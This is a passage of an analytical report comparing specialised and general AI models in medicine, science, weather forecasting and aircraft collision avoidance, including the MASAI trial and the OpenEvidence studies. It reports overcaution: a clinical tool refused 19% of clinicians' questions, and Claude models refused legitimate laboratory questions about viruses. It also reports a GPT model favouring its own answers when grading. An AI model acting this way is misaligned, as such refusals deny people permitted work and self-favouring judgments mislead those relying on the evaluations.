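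Discarding data can help the class with the highest error rate by changing the proportions of the classes, rather than by making the dataset smaller. Vysogorets and colleagues explain this with two classes whose measurements follow overlapping bell curves. One class's measurements centre on −1, while the other's centre on 1 and vary twice as much. With equal numbers of each, the cut-off that minimises average error gets 4.8% of the first class wrong and 12.1% of the second. If the developer keeps twice as many examples of the second class as of the first, the cut-off moves and both error rates become 9.1%. This lowers the second class's error rate but raises the average from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

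A hospital might well accept that trade, since an extra false alarm usually does less harm than a missed tumour. It would first have to know which groups to protect. DRoP works with labelled classes, and if the data are labelled only "cancer" and "no cancer", the hospital can't tell from the labels that a model is failing on one aggressive type of tumour. The hospital also needs enough separate cases to measure each group's error. With 10 test scans of a rare disease, one more mistake changes the estimate by 10 percentage points. Vysogorets and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on classes and "only scratched the surface" of how models perform across other groups.

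Which cases suffer matters more in high-stakes work, because some errors there do more harm than others. A photo app that mislabels unusual birds is still useful, but if a diagnostic model misses an unusual cancer, high average accuracy over thousands of healthy patients doesn't make up for it. Staff may also need the most help with rare cases, because they have seen few of them. And a case that is rare in the training data could be common at another hospital that uses the model.

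When a developer knows which cases are rare, it is sensible to keep all of them. In the example of 10,000 scans, the 50 rare ones are only 0.5% of the data, so discarding them would barely shrink the dataset. When the developer doesn't know, keeping the whole dataset is usually safer, and training a narrow model on all of it may take little compute. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on even the full *s1* dataset took only 394 chip-hours, and most models that read scans are much smaller.

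## Specialised and general models on the same tests

Small specialised models often beat the best general models at sorting text or predicting a single outcome. When doctors or scientists can ask anything, general models usually do better, although two studies from June 2026 disagree about one widely used medical product. Almost none of the specialised models in these comparisons were trained on minimal data, so the results are more useful for choosing a product than for deciding what data to train on.

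### Finding relations in text

Relation extraction means identifying how the people, places and things in a text are connected, for example that one person married another. It is a bounded task if the developer fixes the list of possible relations in advance. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, fine-tuned five small language models on labelled examples and tested them on nine datasets. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported relations that are correct) with recall (the share of real relations that the model finds):

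F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a model with 80% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of about 0.69. On news, encyclopedia and web text, GPT-5.4 averaged about 0.69, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66, and the best fine-tuned model with under a billion parameters averaged 0.83.

The small models were trained on labelled examples, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received only brief instructions. Every dataset has its own conventions, such as whether living in a city counts as being from it, and a model can hardly infer these without examples. Christou and Tsoumakas accept that small models aren't inherently better at the task. RoBERTa, an older kind of model that assigns labels but doesn't write text, also beat both general models after training, which suggests that the labelled examples explain the small models' advantage.

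On fiction and biography, the fine-tuned models averaged 0.83 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.58, an even larger apparent gap. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled one of the two datasets. GPT-5.4 scored 0.83 on the other, which people had labelled, so it must have scored about 0.33 on the one GPT-4o labelled. A model trained on GPT-4o's labels learns to reproduce them, including the mistakes, while GPT-5.4 loses points whenever its answers differ from those labels.

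The best small model began as Qwen2.5-0.5B, a general model, so its training data wasn't minimal. Still, the result is encouraging for an organisation with a fixed task and enough labelled data. The model runs on one consumer graphics card, so private documents can stay on site.

### Choosing from a list of options

Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, takes a question and up to 255 possible answers and gives each answer a probability. It doesn't write text. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares Jev with 19 general language models on 13 multiple-choice tests.

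Jev had the best score on two of them, 95.0% on academic questions (MMLU-Redux) and 97.6% on grade-school science (ARC-Challenge), but led by less than a point on each. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, it scored 75.0%, below all 19 general models. Even Mistral-7B, a small model that Jev beat by at least 13 points on every other test, scored slightly higher.

The likely reason is that a general model can write out its working before it answers, while Jev has to choose straight away. Jev was 1.2 points behind the median frontier model on MMLU and 5.8 points behind on MMLU-Pro, which covers similar subjects but needs more reasoning. Earlier research found that writing out the steps raised GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro. So a task can have fixed inputs and outputs and still be hard for a narrow system. For example, a pharmacist's tool that picks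 a dose from five options may need the same arithmetic as one that writes the dose down.

The individual scores are less reliable than this pattern. Li and colleagues ran Jev and the frontier models only once on each test, and took many of the older models' scores from other publications that used different settings. On a test of common sense, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.2% and the much weaker Mistral-7B scored 77.6%, probably more because of the set-up than the models. On another test, Jev scored 6.2 points lower than in an independent evaluation, perhaps because the two teams presented the options differently.

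Jev can produce only a narrow range of outputs, but it answers questions on dozens of academic subjects and in many languages, so it almost certainly learned from broad data. Its results suggest that a developer can restrict a model's outputs without losing much performance on knowledge questions, but they aren't evidence for leaving subjects out of the training data.

### Predicting what will happen to patients

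Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, built Lang1, a family of models for making predictions that hospitals need, using records from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. They tested models on five tasks: predicting readmission within 30 days, death within 30 days, length of stay, other illnesses and refused insurance claims.

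The tests used AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't. Guessing gives 50%. Without fine-tuning, both general and specialised models did poorly, scoring between 36.6% and 71.7%, on every task except predicting death. After fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter version of Lang1 beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64% to 6.75%. It also worked well on records from another health system.

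This comparison is fairer than the one for relation extraction because both sides were fine-tuned. Lang1's remaining advantage probably comes from the clinical text in its pretraining. But that text was 80 billion tokens, while another 627 billion, or 89% of the total, came from the internet. Fine-tuning on several tasks together also improved results on other tasks. Lang1's results are good evidence for adding hospital records to a model's training data, but not for removing the other data.

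*Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) gives similar evidence from tEHR, a system that adapts a pretrained language model to the coded entries in patients' records. tEHR scored 0.424 on a measure of how well a model picks out the few intensive care patients who die. CLMBR-T, a model pretrained on patient records, scored 0.406 after fine-tuning, and a model that worked from the medical codes scored 0.370. General knowledge of language seems to help even when the input is a list of codes, but only after training on real records. Some of the competing models were better calibrated (their predicted risks were closer to the actual rates), which might matter more to a hospital than a small difference in ranking.

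*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found the same advantage for fine-tuned specialists on this kind of work. Its clinical models, with 345 million parameters, substantially outperformed much larger general models that saw examples only in their instructions. General models have improved greatly since then, but a model trained on thousands of a hospital's own outcomes still has information that no general model can get from a prompt.

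### The dispute over OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer doctors' questions with the help of medical literature. Both use language models and cover all of medicine, so they are specialised but not narrow. In June 2026 the journal Nature Medicine published a comparison of the two with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Vishwanath and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, carried it out in three stages:

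1. **Exam questions.** The systems answered 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Gemini came first with 97.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, while OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%.
2. **Health conversations.** They answered 500 prompts from HealthBench, a test made by OpenAI, and three AI models graded the answers against criteria written with physicians. GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, against 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate.
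3. **Real questions.** They answered 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU Langone's internal version of GPT. Three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing which system wrote it. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52, while OpenEvidence averaged 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17.

Google's free AI Overview, which the researchers added as a baseline, scored 3.27 in the last stage, about the same as the clinical tools. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84. In their notes on poor answers, the physicians most often cited missing clinical content, and they mentioned disorganised answers far more often for OpenEvidence than for any other system. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the three general models. Refusing can be the right choice when the evidence is thin, but it doesn't help a doctor who needs an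 answer.

The journal also published the reviewers' reports, which were harsh at first. One reviewer objected that an OpenAI model had won on HealthBench, a test that OpenAI had made and that only an OpenAI model had graded. The reviewer also pointed out that general models might have seen the public questions during training. The researchers responded by adding the physicians' stage, which is the best evidence in the study because its questions had never been public. An earlier version from December 2025, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, didn't include this stage. The researchers also replaced the single AI grader with three from different companies and agreed to treat HealthBench as supplementary.

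The comparison was imperfect because the researchers tested the clinical tools and the general models differently. They typed questions into the clinical tools' websites, which had no public programming interface, but queried the general models directly. They collected the clinical tools' answers for the first two stages between September and November 2025, and the general models' answers in February 2026. Reviewers also noted that another safety test, NOHARM, had found a medical model very slightly ahead of the best general one.

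Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the study and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. According to OpenEvidence, the researchers had asked for access to its system to power their own medical AI, and the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the rules required. Oermann is also an author of the Lang1 paper, which argues that general models aren't clinical enough for hospital operations, so he has published evidence on both sides of the debate over specialised and general models.

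### A study that favoured OpenEvidence

Later that month, another team got the opposite result. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. Physicians in the relevant specialty saw two answers side by side, without the systems' names, and chose the better one on five measures.

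The main result was each system's win difference, the percentage of its comparisons in which physicians preferred it minus the percentage in which they preferred its rival, with ties included in the total. OpenEvidence scored +24.7 for accuracy, +29.6 for clinical usefulness and +38.8 for the quality of its sources. For accuracy, Claude scored −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Physicians tended to mark down shorter answers, and GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, but OpenEvidence led on accuracy even when its answer was shorter.

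None of the authors has an affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company helped two of them plan the data collection, ran the survey, paid the physicians and supplied the main set of questions from its own platform. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed the evaluation. Respondents with OpenEvidence accounts favoured it more strongly on accuracy (+33.8) than those without (+22.6).

Feng and colleagues sensibly fixed the statistical analysis in advance, had Feng run it without knowing which system was which, and released the questions, answers and ratings. They also repeated the comparison with 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 14.1. The company's choice of questions may have enlarged its lead, but probably doesn't account for all of it.

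Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer general models can't be the reason their results disagree. It ranked first among the systems physicians rated at NYU but lost to OpenEvidence in the later study. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, and Feng and colleagues had direct access to it instead of using the website. Scoring answers one at a time may also reward different qualities from comparing them side by side. The source of the questions probably matters too. In each study, they came from users of the kind of system that won, and clinicians may ask a chatbot for help with reasoning or writing and a reference tool for facts and citations.

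The later study also gives a reason to distrust AI graders. Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers. The models mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but their combined ranking had almost no relation to the physicians' ranking. GPT-5.5 also strongly favoured its own answers when judging accuracy. The AI graders at NYU followed written criteria, which may have made them more reliable, but the physicians' ratings are still much better evidence.

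Neither study measured whether patients did better, which would take a clinical trial. Some doctors already use both kinds of system. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

### Patients' cases and laboratory evidence

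Other tests with open-ended questions have mostly favoured general models. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,756 cases from online medical communities and uses marking criteria based on verified physicians' advice. New cases are added every week because models may have seen old ones in training. Of the 38 models, 32 did worse on cases that appeared after their training data ended, which suggests that some had seen the older cases.

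GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2%, and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%. The results are more mixed than Yan and colleagues' conclusion that general models consistently outperform medical ones. Baichuan M3 beat every general model outside the GPT series except Grok 4.1. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 18.3%. An OpenAI model did the marking, which might have helped GPT-5.2, but bias towards OpenAI models can't fully explain the result because GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, scored only about 5%.

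The researchers examined each leading model's 100 worst answers and found that few of the errors came from a lack of medical knowledge. The most common problem, in 35% to 48% of them, was failing to fit the facts to the patient, for example by ignoring another illness. Training on more medical text might not fix this. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found that medical models did no better than several general ones, apart from MedGemma-27B, which often came second. The paper warns that the models differed in age and scale, so the result doesn't show that medical fine-tuning is useless.

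An older result favoured the specialised model. *GastroGPT* describes a model for stomach and bowel specialists. Experts rated it 8.1 out of 10, against 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Google's Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. The test used ten simulated cases, and all three general models are now obsolete. A hospital that chose the specialised model on this evidence would need to repeat the comparison with current models.

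*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 24 general models and four science models could interpret laboratory evidence such as spectra and microscope images. On its 1,116 questions, the general models averaged 37.3% and the science models 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, while the best science model scored 29.0%. All four science models belong to the Intern-S series, so the comparison tests one product line more than scientific specialisation. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of specialisation from those of size, training and settings.

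Some general models were also at a disadvantage on SEE because they refused to answer. Claude models refused some questions about how viruses interact with their hosts, and Han and colleagues marked the refusals as wrong. A laboratory with a legitimate need for the answers would meet the same refusals. A specialised model with fewer restrictions might serve it better, but the dual-use dilemma would remain.

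### General models in specialists' territory

Some general models have overtaken specialised versions of their own predecessors. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, which OpenAI made by giving its general model o1 further training in coding and adding a procedure, designed by its engineers, for generating many programs and choosing which to submit. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, o1-ioi placed in the 49th percentile. It reached the gold-medal standard only when OpenAI relaxed the limit on submissions. A later general model, o3, reached that standard on the same problems within the normal limit and without the special procedure.

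This result fits Sutton's argument that general methods eventually overtake expert design. But o3 was a newer model with more training, so the comparison doesn't rule out that specialising o3 would have improved it. The contest also tests programming, which general models are trained heavily on because programs are easy to check automatically. Developers have far fewer clear right answers to train models on for hospital work.

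Protein design has usually needed specialised biology models. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. The work still used specialised models to help supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test.

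### What else differs between the models

In every comparison below, the specialised and general systems differed in some important way besides specialisation:

| Test | Specialised system | General system | Another difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation extraction (F1) | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B: 0.83 | GPT-5.4: 0.69 | Only the small model trained on labelled examples |
| MathQA | Jev: 75.0% | Qwen3.8-Max: 94.4% | Jev can't write out its working |
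| Questions to NYU's GPT (out of 4) | OpenEvidence: 3.24 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 3.62 | The questions came from users of a general model |
| Questions to OpenEvidence (win difference for accuracy) | OpenEvidence: +24.7 | Claude Opus 4.8: −1.5 | The questions came from OpenEvidence's users |
| LiveMedBench | Baichuan M3: 25.6% | GPT-5.2: 39.2% | Different developers, sizes and training |
| SEE | Intern-S2 Preview-397B: 29.0% | Gemini 4 Argon: 54.9% | Different developers, sizes and training |

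General models often have the advantage of being larger and newer, because the largest AI companies spend far more on training than most makers of medical models and release new versions more often. Nobody can tell from LiveMedBench whether Baichuan M3 lost because it specialises in medicine or because its developer had less money. Specialised models often benefit from fine-tuning on labelled examples, and a general model might close much of the gap with the same fine-tuning.

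MedGemma, a family of medical models from Google, can be compared more closely with general models because Gemma 3 models come in the same sizes. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma did only slightly worse than the Gemma 3 models on general tests. It also beat much larger general models on medical images, and its smallest version cost about 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. So specialisation can add medical skill and save money with little loss of general ability. But a model that keeps its general ability offers little of the safety that supporters of narrow models hope for.

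None of this evidence directly tests the proposal to train on minimal data. The relation-extraction model began as a general one, most of Lang1's training text came from the internet, and OpenEvidence's developers don't disclose how they built it. The results therefore don't show whether a model could learn the same job from data on its own subject alone. Even where these systems lost, a well-funded narrow model for a single bounded task might do much better than an underfunded one for all of medicine.

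### A fair comparison

A fair test should measure the effect of specialised training separately from the question of which finished product to choose. Researchers could take two copies of one base model and train one further on medical text and the other on general text, with equal amounts of computation, then fine-tune both on the same examples. The difference between their results would measure what specialisation adds. Testing whether a model could do without general data would require the larger experiment outlined earlier, which includes models trained from scratch.

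A hospital comparing finished products only wants to know which works better, so it doesn't need to match their computation. It does need versions released at about the same time, and it should test them in the same week with the same tools. On SEE, access to web search and code execution raised Qwen3.8 Flash from 36.6% to 45.5%. That gain of nearly nine points is large compared with the gap of about 12 points between the average general and science models. On new LiveMedBench cases, looking up medical literature raised a small Qwen model from 8.7% to 15.5%, but GPT-5.2 only from 36.8% to 37.2%. A comparison without tools could therefore make a small specialist look much worse than it would be in use.

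The hospital should collect questions from staff before they choose which system to ask, so that neither product is tested on questions from its own users. Physicians in the right specialty should judge the answers without knowing which system produced them, and neither company should recruit or pay the physicians. The hospital should also report refusals and results on rare conditions separately.

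Finally, the test has to be large enough to catch rare but dangerous answers. Vishwanath and colleagues found no significant difference between systems in harmful content, but they used only 100 real questions. If a system gives a dangerous answer to one question in 100, there is a 37% chance that a random set of 100 questions will produce none. For a danger that arises once in 1,000 questions, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

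n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

Showing that one system is safer than another would take many more.

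## Narrow systems already used where errors are costly

Some narrow systems have already had tests large enough to catch fairly rare errors. Transpara, which scores mammograms, took part in a trial of more than 100,000 women. Machine-learned weather models can be checked every day against the actual weather. Researchers have proved how prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance behave over whole ranges of inputs. These cases are good evidence that narrow systems can do important work, but none of them was built with a small amount of data. A narrow task also doesn't guarantee success, since a model for predicting sepsis did badly when outside researchers checked it.

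### The MASAI trial of breast screening

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening or screening with the AI system Transpara. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, one radiologist read each mammogram that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read each one it scored 10. Only 7.2% of the mammograms scored 10.

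Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the radiologists looked at each image before turning on the software's marks. The software also flagged the roughly 1% of mammograms it rated riskiest. The radiologists had instructions to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9%.

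The main question was whether more cancers would slip through. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Together, the two papers give these results:

| | With Transpara | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
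| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The clearest benefit is the 44% cut in reading, which came with almost no change in false positives. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) also reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support (82 versus 93), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI support was at most 20% worse than standard screening on this measure. It passed that test but didn't establish that AI support was better.

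Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, which is 338 / (338 + 82) for the Transpara group. It rose mainly because screening found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found later, but some might never have harmed the patient. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

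The results for rarer types of cancer were mixed. Screening with Transpara found 16 triple-negative tumours, compared with 6 for standard screening. This is reassuring because Transpara had missed some tumours of this type in the study by Lehnen and colleagues. But it found only 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 for standard screening, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

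MASAI is good evidence that a narrow system and one radiologist can replace two radiologists for most mammograms. It doesn't show that the system could work alone, because at least one radiologist read every image. When the software failed to process 342 mammograms, those women got standard screening. The trial also didn't include a general AI model, so it can't show that a narrow one is better. It took place in one country with one type of X-ray machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. The system, Transpara, was developed using more than 200,000 mammograms, so a narrow task doesn't necessarily mean a small training set.

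Other narrow medical systems have done well in trials. Sánchez describes one that checked 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reviewing its results at the clinic. It caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, software that highlights growths during the procedure raised the share of patients found to have a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%.

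In another colonoscopy study, however, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. If routine AI use caused the drop, a hospital whose narrow tool breaks down may detect less than it did before adopting the tool.

### Weather forecasting

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began using its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, AIFS, for daily forecasts in February 2025. It runs alongside a traditional model that calculates the weather from the laws of physics. According to ECMWF (2025), AIFS outperforms the best physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The US weather agency, NOAA, also runs AI models in operation, including a system that combines AI and physics-based forecasts.

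AIFS learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. *AIFS* (2024) lists the model's training data as ECMWF's own records of the atmosphere and ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. AIFS is therefore some of the best evidence that a model can learn a demanding skill from data on a single subject, since predicting the weather is much harder than classifying text.

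AIFS still depends on other systems. Its ERA5 training data combines observations with a physics-based model. AIFS also starts each forecast from the same estimate of current conditions as the physics-based model, and that estimate combines about 60 million observations with an earlier short-term forecast. Like the small language models that Mistral cut from larger ones, AIFS depends on an existing model, but that model is a simulation of the atmosphere, not a general AI model.

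The main worry about learned forecasts is that they might fail in weather more extreme than anything in their training data. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind more than ECMWF's physics-based forecast did. Two papers from October 2026 argue that the test was unfair because the AI models had been trained to minimise squared error, which leads a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes. For example, if tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, the best forecast by that measure is 39°C. If the record is 40°C, that forecast falls below it even though there is a 50% chance of a new record.

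An ensemble avoids this problem by producing many forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on heat over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast looked, 39% to 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, a Google model, the figure was 9% to 17%. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, but the AI models still gave better probabilities of a record.

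Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than anything from 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 had trained on weather up to 2021. Some of those records may therefore have been within the range of its training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Beyond the record* by measuring records against data up to 2021. The four AI ensembles they tested still beat the physics-based ensemble for heat and cold at almost every forecast length and record margin. For wind, the advantage shrank as the records became more extreme and the forecast length increased.

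Both studies cover only one year, and their results depend partly on which reconstruction of the weather they treat as the truth. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing the reconstruction could reverse the ranking of some older models. Still, these results are encouraging for narrow AI, since people most expect it to fail in rare cases.

### Collision avoidance and formal verification

Testing can't cover every situation an aircraft might meet. If a network is small enough, researchers can try formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the network's output has some property for every input in a given range. The best-known example is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft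 hardware. Its developers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested ten properties of these networks. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The option with the lowest score is the network's advice. One property covers every input that meets all these conditions:

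- The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
- It is within 0.06 radians (about 3°) of straight ahead.
- It is flying almost directly towards the system's own aircraft.
- The system's own aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the other at 960 or more.

Katz and colleagues proved that under these conditions, none of the 42 networks they checked would advise "clear of conflict". The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no number of tests could do. But the guarantee is very limited, because at those speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second, and if they were at the same height, even good advice would come too late. A proof covers only the properties someone chose to check, so they have to choose useful ones.

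The difficulty of a proof comes from the network's units. Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and applies

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Each unit either passes on a positive total unchanged (the unit is "on") or turns a negative total into 0 (the unit is "off"). For any given combination of on and off units, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds, so a standard method can determine whether any input breaks the property. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for each of these 300-unit networks.

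Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, avoids most of this by fixing a unit as on or off only when it has to. For the head-on property, it needed an average of at most 22 such choices in a row. Larger ranges of input are harder to check because more units can be on for some inputs and off for others. The program ran out of time on a property that covered nearly every input one network accepts. It also found a case in which a network's advice disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to fix the disagreement by retraining. The calculations involved some rounding, so even the successful proofs were not certain to be correct.

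The system gives new advice every second, and each turn the aircraft makes changes its next inputs, so proving that each piece of advice is sensible doesn't prove that the aircraft will stay apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters instead. They started from near-collisions, with the aircraft within 500 feet of each other at the same height, and worked backwards to see whether the system's advice could lead there. To make this manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, then checked any failures on the original networks.

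The researchers found failures within a minute, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder flying in a straight line. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path and the system turned it back. They proved safety only for the rounded version and only at restricted speeds, for example when the system's own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second.

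Simulations revealed some of these dangers but missed the most surprising ones. For aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million random encounters produced an average of 17 near-collisions. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07, so most batches of that size contained none. These results strongly support the use of formal verification, but they also show that a small network with a clearly defined task can still be unsafe.

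Bak and Tran's method only has to run the network on each combination of rounded input values, so it would work on a network of any size if there were few enough combinations. Five inputs with 100 possible values each produce 10 billion combinations. An image with 150,000 inputs would produce 100 to the power of 150,000. Most other methods also slow down as the network grows.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, call verification an open problem despite years of effort. The competition included the collision-avoidance networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, and an image classifier with 138 million. For one set of tests, researchers shrank vision transformers, a common type of image model, to about 70,000 parameters so that the verification programs might be able to verify them. These small models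 classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Today's leading language models are far larger than any network in the competition.

Deciding what a proof about images should establish is also hard. A typical property is that the network's answer stays the same if every pixel changes slightly. For a mammogram, that would show the answer is stable but not that it is right, because nobody can write down a formula for what cancer looks like. Some infrastructure tasks are more promising. One set of networks in the competition predicts how electricity should flow through a power grid, and the properties to check include the maximum load on each line. Engineers already know those limits, so they can state exactly which outputs the network must never produce.

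### The sepsis model and distribution shift

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold a model with the seemingly bounded task of using a patient's record to score their risk of developing sepsis. In an external validation published in 2021, the model's AUROC was 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

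An external validation tests a model on patients from somewhere other than where its developers built it. A common reason for bad results is distribution shift, which means that the cases a model sees in use differ statistically from those it learned from. If x is the information about a patient and y is what happens to that patient, two things can change:

- **The inputs, P(x).** A new hospital may have older patients or order blood tests at different times.
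- **What the inputs mean, P(y | x).** The same test result may predict a different outcome if doctors at the new hospital start treatment sooner.

Sánchez uses the sepsis model as an example of a system that can drift unnoticed, and reports that routine use hadn't revealed the problem. That is plausible, because each doctor sees only a few patients and one wrong score looks like bad luck. Seeing the pattern requires comparing scores with outcomes across many patients. But poor performance in a new setting doesn't prove that distribution shift caused it, since the model may never have been very good. Testing it on recent patients from the hospitals where it was developed would help separate these explanations.

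AIFS is a clearer example because ECMWF knew exactly what had changed. Before upgrading its physics-based system, ECMWF tested the first version of AIFS with the upgraded system's estimates of current conditions. Errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%, although neither AIFS nor the weather had changed. Clare, Hahner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that ECMWF then fine-tuned a new version on several months of the new data. This removed the problem almost everywhere, but a small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic, probably because the new data included little winter sea ice. ECMWF introduced the new AIFS and the upgraded physics-based system together on 12 May 2026.

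ECMWF could do this because it controlled both systems, had the correct answers and tested the change before anyone relied on it. A hospital that buys a model from one company and its record software from another may have none of these advantages. Distribution shift can affect general models too, but a model trained on more varied data may be less likely to receive inputs unlike any in its training data. With a narrow model, the hospital can at least make a short list of the inputs and outcomes it needs to monitor.

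### Approval for a stated use

Medical regulators approve a device for an intended use, a statement of what the device is for and who should use it. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes Transpara as cleared in the United States and the European Union for use as an aid to radiologists while reading mammograms. Testers can use this kind of statement to decide which images to collect, who should take part and what counts as an error. In the trial of the eye-disease system, the developers likewise had to reach accuracy levels fixed in advance.

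The stated use also makes it easier to notice when people start using a system for something else. MASAI tested Transpara for two different uses, helping a radiologist read an image and deciding whether a second radiologist would see it. Without the trial, evidence that Transpara was a good reading aid wouldn't have justified using one reader instead of two for most women.

General language models are a poor fit for this approval system. A company could seek approval for a general model to do one job, such as listing drug interactions, and test it much like a narrow one. But the model would still answer other questions, and the approval would not show how well it answers them. Approval for answering any clinical question would require evidence on an almost endless range of cases.

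In both the United States and the European Union, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on whether its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A company that sells a general assistant and makes no medical claims for it can often avoid medical-device rules, even if doctors use it to help with diagnoses. Software that reads mammograms can therefore face stricter oversight than a chatbot that gives advice about cancer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act.

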